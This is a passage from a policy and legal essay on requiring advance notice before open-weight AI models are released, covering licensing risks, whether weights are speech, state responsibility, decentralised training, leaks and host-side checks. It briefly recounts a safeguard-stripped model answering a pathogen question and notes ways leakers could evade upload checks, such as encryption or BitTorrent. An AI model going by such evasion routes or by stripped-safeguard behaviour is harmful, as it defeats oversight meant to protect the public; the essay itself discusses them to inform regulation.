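This is good advice, but it doesn't answer the objection. A ministry in Nairobi that runs Qwen on rented Chinese servers could move the model file to other servers, which it couldn't do with a rented closed model. Such countries have reason to fear a licensing system controlled by another state. If Beijing or Washington can refuse a release, it can do so for commercial or political reasons, and Kenya would have no say.

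Notice could help countries that rely on open models, depending on who receives it. These countries are also exposed to attacks that use open models, and they often have fewer people to defend their networks. A confidential filing in Beijing would not help them. With a public entry, like those on the Cartagena Protocol's website, a ministry could learn that a stronger model was coming and what kind of harm its developer had tested for. Advocates of sovereignty should therefore oppose a licence and ask for wider notice.

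### Would notice turn into a licence?

A government that is told of coming releases, and has an office to review them and a deadline to act, needs only one more power to block them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that something like this happened to closed models in the summer of 2026. In its account, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models ten days after the president's order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. On 8 July, the administration was reported to have approved a broad launch.

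No law required OpenAI to wait for that approval. But it had just seen what happened to a competitor, and a company can't easily refuse a request from an administration that can shut down its product. An administration with this power could also use it to reward its friends. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical White House that secretly gives one party's committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other party's.

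The episode is strong evidence that a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice, but weaker evidence that notice was the cause. Officials acted against Anthropic with a power they already had, before anyone had written the voluntary framework and after the models were on sale. A government that wants to block a release can do so without a notification system, though it would know less about when to act. The American government's rules on encryption code instead became looser over time, as it replaced licences with emails and later stopped asking for most of those emails.

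China's draft better supports the worry that notification could turn into licensing. It would grant open releases a licence automatically, but officials could later make approval less automatic without a new law. If developers only had to file a notice, they would not need permission to release, and a legislature would have to add that requirement openly.

The remedies the think tank proposes for closed models would also suit open-weight models, which it mentions explicitly. It accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to define that power and require officials to disclose its use, with court review and possibly a congressional override. A notice law could similarly say that the lab may publish when the notice period ends, and that officials can stop it only under a separate law with its own requirements for evidence and appeal.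 This provision couldn't bind a later legislature or prevent officials from pressuring the lab informally. Requiring notice instead of banning release weakens this objection less than it weakens the others.

### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a rule about publishing weights may also be subject to the First Amendment, which forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. The Abundance Institute's *NTIA Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) argues that the amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are government acts that stop speech before it is published. Most of the relevant cases concern encryption.

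In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required the State Department's permission to publish it, and the department refused for both his source code and the paper that described it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts the litigation that followed. A district court held that the code, like the paper, was speech. An appeals court agreed on the narrower grounds that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It declined to say the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court then agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew its opinion, but the government settled before they could rule. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, although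 other courts have cited it widely.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is binding only in its own region, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted the program's function and not its message. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, Judge Pillard, writing for a different appeals court, rejected the claim that a law against distributing such tools was, on its face, overbroad and a prior restraint. A developer could therefore lose a challenge to a notification rule even if the court agreed that weights are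 speech.

Rozenshtein doubts that the developer would get that far. A programmer can read a page of Python and understand it, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading billions of numbers. He argues that weights resemble object code because their main function is to direct a machine, and that they don't become speech just because someone could learn from them. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing it to someone to take apart is the best way to explain how it works. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) similarly expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights that training produces.

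An article in Lawfare contends that language models are models of expressive activity and have a good claim to be "pure speech", which would oblige the government to meet the strictest constitutional test. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on what models produce, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot may give an opinion that everyone at the company rejects, so its outputs are hard to understand as one person's message to another. It accepts that some laws about models could still be unconstitutional.

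Rozenshtein himself raises the most difficult case for his argument, that of video games. Nobody reads a game's file, but the government can't ban the game's sale, because players have a right to what it expresses. Users of a model might have a similar right. He answers that most people use models through a hosted service and don't need the weights. That is true of most people, but someone who runs an open model because the hosted ones refuse a lawful request does need them. A court that recognized such a user's right could protect the release of weights without deciding that the weights themselves are speech.

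Courts will probably treat weights mostly as function rather than speech, but this is only a prediction. A later dispute over files for 3D-printed guns also ended in a settlement that left the question open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections regardless.

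### How a duty to file differs from a prior restraint

A rule that only requires a filing doesn't stop anyone from publishing. The constitutional difficulty grows with each power that the law adds.

| Rule | Effect on publication | Main First Amendment question, if weights are speech |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | None, if the lab files | Can the government compel these statements? |
| Fixed waiting period | A delay | Is the delay short, and the reason good enough? |
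| Licence | Officials can forbid it | Does the scheme have clear standards, deadlines and prompt access to a court? |
| Secrecy order for AI research | Officials can forbid it | Is the threat direct, immediate and irreparable? |

The last two rows follow a distinction that Mark and Scher draw. They expect that a secrecy order for research would count as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. A licence for releasing a model would be an administrative restraint, and they think courts would probably allow it even if the First Amendment protected models, because the licensing procedure would include safeguards for developers. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court to enforce a refusal. Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a new law, because an agency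 could not claim so large a power under an existing one.

Sexton's compulsory vetting and MacCarthy's ban on models that fail would both fall in the third row. A filing falls in the first, where the objection concerns compelled speech. The government can usually require a business to state plain facts, such as a release date or the size of a model, but it has a weaker case when it demands opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Requiring a lab to report its test scores would probably be easier to defend in court than requiring it to explain why society should accept the remaining risk.

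If the law bars a lab from releasing its weights until it files, filing becomes a condition of publishing, and a court may treat the rule as a licensing requirement, even if officials always grant the licence. Congress could avoid most of that problem by fining labs that fail to file, without prohibiting the release. But a lab willing to pay the fine could then publish without warning anyone.

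## Who would have to give notice when the releaser is not a state?

Under international law, states are expected to warn each other, but companies, universities, volunteers and occasionally thieves publish nearly all model weights. Moonshot has no obligation to Brazil under the duty of prevention. Human rights law, on which Druzin and colleagues rely, does not yet bind private developers either. Moonshot will therefore have to file a notice only if a government's own law requires it.

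### When a private release becomes a state's responsibility

Under the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state breaches international law when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A private company's release is attributable to a state only in narrow cases. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, including city governments, and, under Article 8, for those of people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state can also adopt a private act as its own afterwards, as Iran did with the 1979 seizure of the American embassy.

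The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it, because the United States had not controlled the particular operations. By that strict standard, a model's release would be attributed to a government that ordered the lab to upload the weights, but not to one that only subsidised the lab and praised open source. An export licence is probably closer to a subsidy, since it permits a release without ordering one.

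Oddly, these rules legally make the Rio de Janeiro city government's release of an open model an act of Brazil, but do not make Moonshot's release of the far larger Kimi K3 an act of China. Lawfare reports that the city published its model, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen, in June 2026.

For most releases, the state's responsibility depends on whether it regulated private activity diligently. Suppose a lab publishes a model without telling anyone, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital abroad. If the lab's state had a filing law, checked that labs complied and fined those that didn't, it would have a good defence against the claim that it should have known. Without such a law, its defence would be much weaker.

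### Passing the duty on

A state can require private parties to give notice, just as the Cartagena Protocol lets exporting states require it of seed companies. A law on releasing weights would have to specify who files, what triggers the duty, how long before the release the filing is due and what happens to a lab that doesn't file. It would also have to require a ministry to forward the notice to other governments. China, California and the European Union have written some of the domestic filing rules, but none of them requires officials to notify other governments.

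Deciding who must file is hard because different people may train, fund, modify and upload the same model. Nuclear treaties deal with a similar problem by making the operator of a power plant liable for an accident, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. Tran lists this "liability channeling" as a principle that might carry over to AI. A notice law could likewise require notice from whoever first makes the weights public.

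| Releaser | Who could notify | Which state would have to answer | If nobody notifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered company | The company | The state where it operates | The state can fine it or restrict its sales |
| University or nonprofit | The institution | The same, or the state directly if the releaser is a public body | Funders can also withhold money or computing |
| Group spread across countries | The organiser, if there is one | The organiser's state, and each participant's for its part | Each state can point to the others |
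| Leaker or thief | The developer, once it discovers the theft | The developer's state for weak security rules, and the leaker's for failing to act | The first warning is the file itself |
| Publisher of a derivative | The person who modified the model | That person's state | Usually nothing, since most derivatives are harmless |

### Companies, universities and nonprofits

A company is the easiest releaser to regulate because it has an address, staff and customers. But a lab could avoid a filing rule by sending finished weights to a subsidiary in a country without one and uploading them from there. China's registration partly closes this gap because sending the weights abroad is itself an export. The EU's law applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market.

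Officials can often tell when a company has failed to file, because companies advertise their releases. Kimi K3, for example, had a public countdown page before its weights went up. If a government required filings and saw such a page but didn't ask about the missing filing, it would struggle to claim that it had been diligent.

Universities and nonprofits may publish even more in advance. Marin, a project that trains models in public for academic research, started its largest run in September 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model has 535 billion weights, about a quarter of the limit in China's draft. It uses 23 billion of them at a time and learns from 18 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb, training it takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. That is a quarter of the European threshold and a fortieth of California's.

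None of those thresholds would require Marin to notify anyone. But it publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it works, and it announced in September that the main training would finish on 1 December. Officials who followed the project had three months' warning, more than Moonshot gave for Kimi K3. Marin also predicted the model's score on a benchmark called Paloma, but Paloma measures how well a model predicts text, so officials couldn't use the score to judge whether the model could break into a hospital's computer systems.

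Fines are a poor way to make a university comply, because it earns little from its models. Whoever supplies the computing has more influence. Marin's computing was a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. In Switzerland, Mozilla reports, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A donor or supercomputing centre could require institutions to file notice as a condition of its support, and turn down the next application from any that didn't.

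### A model trained by volunteers

People can also train one model together over the internet. The largest such run described in detail produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could join without asking permission (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*).

In each round, every participant trained a full copy of the model for about 20 minutes and uploaded a heavily compressed summary of the changes. A program called a validator scored these summaries and selected up to 20 that improved the model. Every participant then applied the same combined update, so the copies matched again. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. That figure counts blockchain identities, which can change hands, so the number of people may be higher. Lidin and colleagues don't report how many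 countries the participants were in.

Covenant AI, the company that organised the run, could have filed a notice. But every participant held the whole model, so any of them could have published it first. The organisers released intermediate versions as well as the final one, so a notice law would have to specify which version counts as the release.

Pluralis Research organised its run differently, splitting a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven parts and giving each machine only one. In 40 days, it trained the model with the help of 330 outside machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Agora* that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". But Pluralis had its own machines on all seven parts and saved the model's state every 500 steps, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. It also ran the service that admitted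 new participants, and could remove a participant by declining to renew its credentials.

So both groups had an organiser that a government could identify. They also depended on ordinary companies. Covenant's participants, for example, exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American firm. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that governments still worry about this kind of training because scattered machines are harder to detect than large data centres and, unlike them, don't belong to a few companies.

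For now, models trained over the internet are too small to matter much for notification. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a twentieth of the European threshold, and performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest internet-trained models had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models. The computing used to train them was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet-trained models would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather that much computing this decade.

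Volunteer projects could reach the European threshold much sooner. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the threshold.

If 20 participants in 20 countries each did a twentieth of the training, with no organiser, responsibility would be hard to assign. Each government could say it had jurisdiction over only 5% of the work. The International Court of Justice's reasoning on climate change counts against that excuse, because it requires states to consider cumulative harm, but it would still be unclear which government should send the notice. China's commerce ministry worries about dangerous technology reaching non-state actors, but in this case non-state actors would be publishing it.

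When training is spread across many countries, a notice duty tied to release works better than one tied to training. Officials may never find 20 machines in 20 countries, but somebody still has to upload the finished model where the public can find it.

### Leaks and theft

Someone who releases a model's weights without permission won't file a notice. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

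In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers had leaked it. Miqu was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch didn't demand its removal and suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

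In both cases only the developer could have warned anyone, and only after it found out. The developer's state might be responsible for failing to require reasonable security, and the leaker's state for failing to act if it knew. If the thief worked for a state's intelligence agency, the theft would be that state's own act. The accusing government would still have to identify the people involved and their link to the state with reasonable certainty, which is difficult if it has only a username.

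The useful duty here is to report a theft quickly, but current reporting rules are weak. In California, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The European Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious security breach involving a model, including theft of its weights.

Five days may be too long. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, a leaker would need about 58 hours to upload one complete copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, so a phone call on the first day could warn the large hosts before the upload finished. A leaker with a fast office connection would finish far sooner.

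### Derivative models

Requiring a filing for every derivative would overwhelm the office. Qwen alone has at least 160,000 derivatives, and spending half an hour on each would take about 40 officials a full year. Most are compressed copies or adaptations to a language or an office task.

Some modified models are dangerous. MacCarthy recounts that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. But a good assessment of the original model would already have covered a version without safeguards, so officials would learn little from a second notice by someone who had only removed them.

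A modified model needs its own notice when the modification adds an ability that the original assessment didn't cover. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power as a rough test, so someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

That threshold looks too high for dangerous skills. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the training compute is about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of $1 million, which would rent 500,000 hours on H100 processors at $2 an hour. Running at 40% of their top speed, the processors would perform about 7 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than half of the threshold. An attacker with that budget could add specialist skills in biology and publish the result without taking on any of the duties.

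A better rule would require notice from anyone who had trained the model on hacking, biology or another listed risk, however much computing they used. Only the person who did the training would know, so the rule would mostly bind honest developers. If such a model appeared without notice, the original developer's state could say that it had regulated the release it knew about, while the modifier's state might not know that the modifier existed.

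### What a host could check

Hosts see the file before the public does, and there are far fewer hosts than uploaders. On dri.es, Buytaert notes that a repository controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on uploaded files and which access restrictions it enforces. Hugging Face already scans uploads for malicious code.

Suppose a law required notice for any model with more than a trillion weights. When a user tried to make such a model public, the host's software could count the weights using the information that common file formats list at the start of each file. The user would then enter a filing number, which the software would check against the government's register. If the number was valid and the notice period had ended, the host would publish the model. Otherwise, it would hold the files and notify the office that keeps the register. Smaller models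 would skip this check, and only a handful of uploads a month would need attention.

This would catch a careless thief or a company that forgot to give notice. It would have missed miqu, which had only about 70 billion weights. Developers could give hosts digital fingerprints of their closed models, but compressing a model changes its fingerprint. A watermark in the weights, like the one Mistral put in miqu, is more promising because it can survive some changes. A leaker could also encrypt the files so that the software couldn't read them, and post the password elsewhere.

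A host can't check what every uploaded model is able to do, because testing one takes weeks. Buytaert's comparison with alcohol suggests a fair limit on the host's liability. In many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. A host could similarly be liable for publishing a very large model without a filing number, since it can see both the size and the missing number, but not for a hidden skill in a model with a valid number.

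Identity checks are more contentious. An article in Just Security objects that export controls would force developers to check who their customers are, "destroying the core of open access". That objection is convincing for downloaders, because a popular model has hundreds of thousands of them. It is much weaker for uploaders of models with more than a trillion weights, because there are few of them and most are companies that want the publicity.

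Cloud providers could apply the same check before they sell access to a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests reporting requirements for cloud providers and the governments that host them, because they would probably detect a violation on their own machines or territory sooner than an international inspector would. But a customer can rent an empty server and load any file onto it, including a model's weights. The provider would have to inspect customers' private data to detect this, which banks and hospitals would not accept.

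### Where hosts cannot help

A host's check works only if the releaser uses that host. An American law could bind Hugging Face but not ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent in China. Releasers can also do without a host. With BitTorrent, the network through which LLaMA leaked, downloaders send pieces of a file to each other, and they need only a short line of text to find each other. No company stores the whole file or can refuse to publish it. Respectable developers have used BitTorrent too. Mistral released its Mixtral model in December 2023 by posting such a line on social media.

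A model's size no longer prevents this. The outside machines in the Pluralis run had a median download speed of 703 megabits a second. At that speed, downloading Kimi K3 would take about five hours if enough other people were sharing it.

Pushing unregistered models onto file-sharing networks would still deter ordinary businesses from using them, just as MacCarthy expects a ban to do. A duty on hosts is therefore a good way to make companies file notice, but it would do little to stop determined people from getting a model.

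### Are leaks the greater danger?

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the database Redis, argues on his blog, antirez, that the debate is about the wrong risk and that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks. He argues that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak it, whereas open models come out after testing and after similar models have been on sale for some time.

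He is right that a leak could be worse than a release. A leak gives defenders no warning, and because labs can keep their strongest models private, a thief might steal a model well ahead of anything the public has. A closed model may also retain dangerous knowledge that a careful developer would have filtered out of an open one, because its developer relies on monitoring and account bans, which no longer work once the weights leak.

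But he cites no leak of weights. The LLaMA and Mistral cases show that one person can leak a model, but both developers had already shared those models outside the company. His description of open releases is also generous, since developers choose how much to test and some have published capable models without reporting any assessment like OpenAI's.

The comparison depends on how likely a leak is. If a leaked frontier model would do 20 times as much harm as a typical open release, leaks are the greater danger only if the chance of a leak is above 5% for each open release. Nobody outside the labs has a good estimate, and the labs have little reason to publish theirs.

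Even if Sanfilippo is right, his argument doesn't count against prior notice. He believes that AI may soon be very dangerous, that no company should judge alone whether its model is safe, and that governments should recognise a joint international safety organisation. That organisation could receive notices of planned releases as well as reports of theft.

His argument does matter for how to assess a model before its release. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to early-access customers, so both leaks came from the kind of limited sharing that staged release and outside testing require. If a law made a lab send its unreleased weights to four testing organisations, someone could steal them from four more places. Testers can avoid most of that risk by retraining the model on the developer's servers without ever holding a copy.
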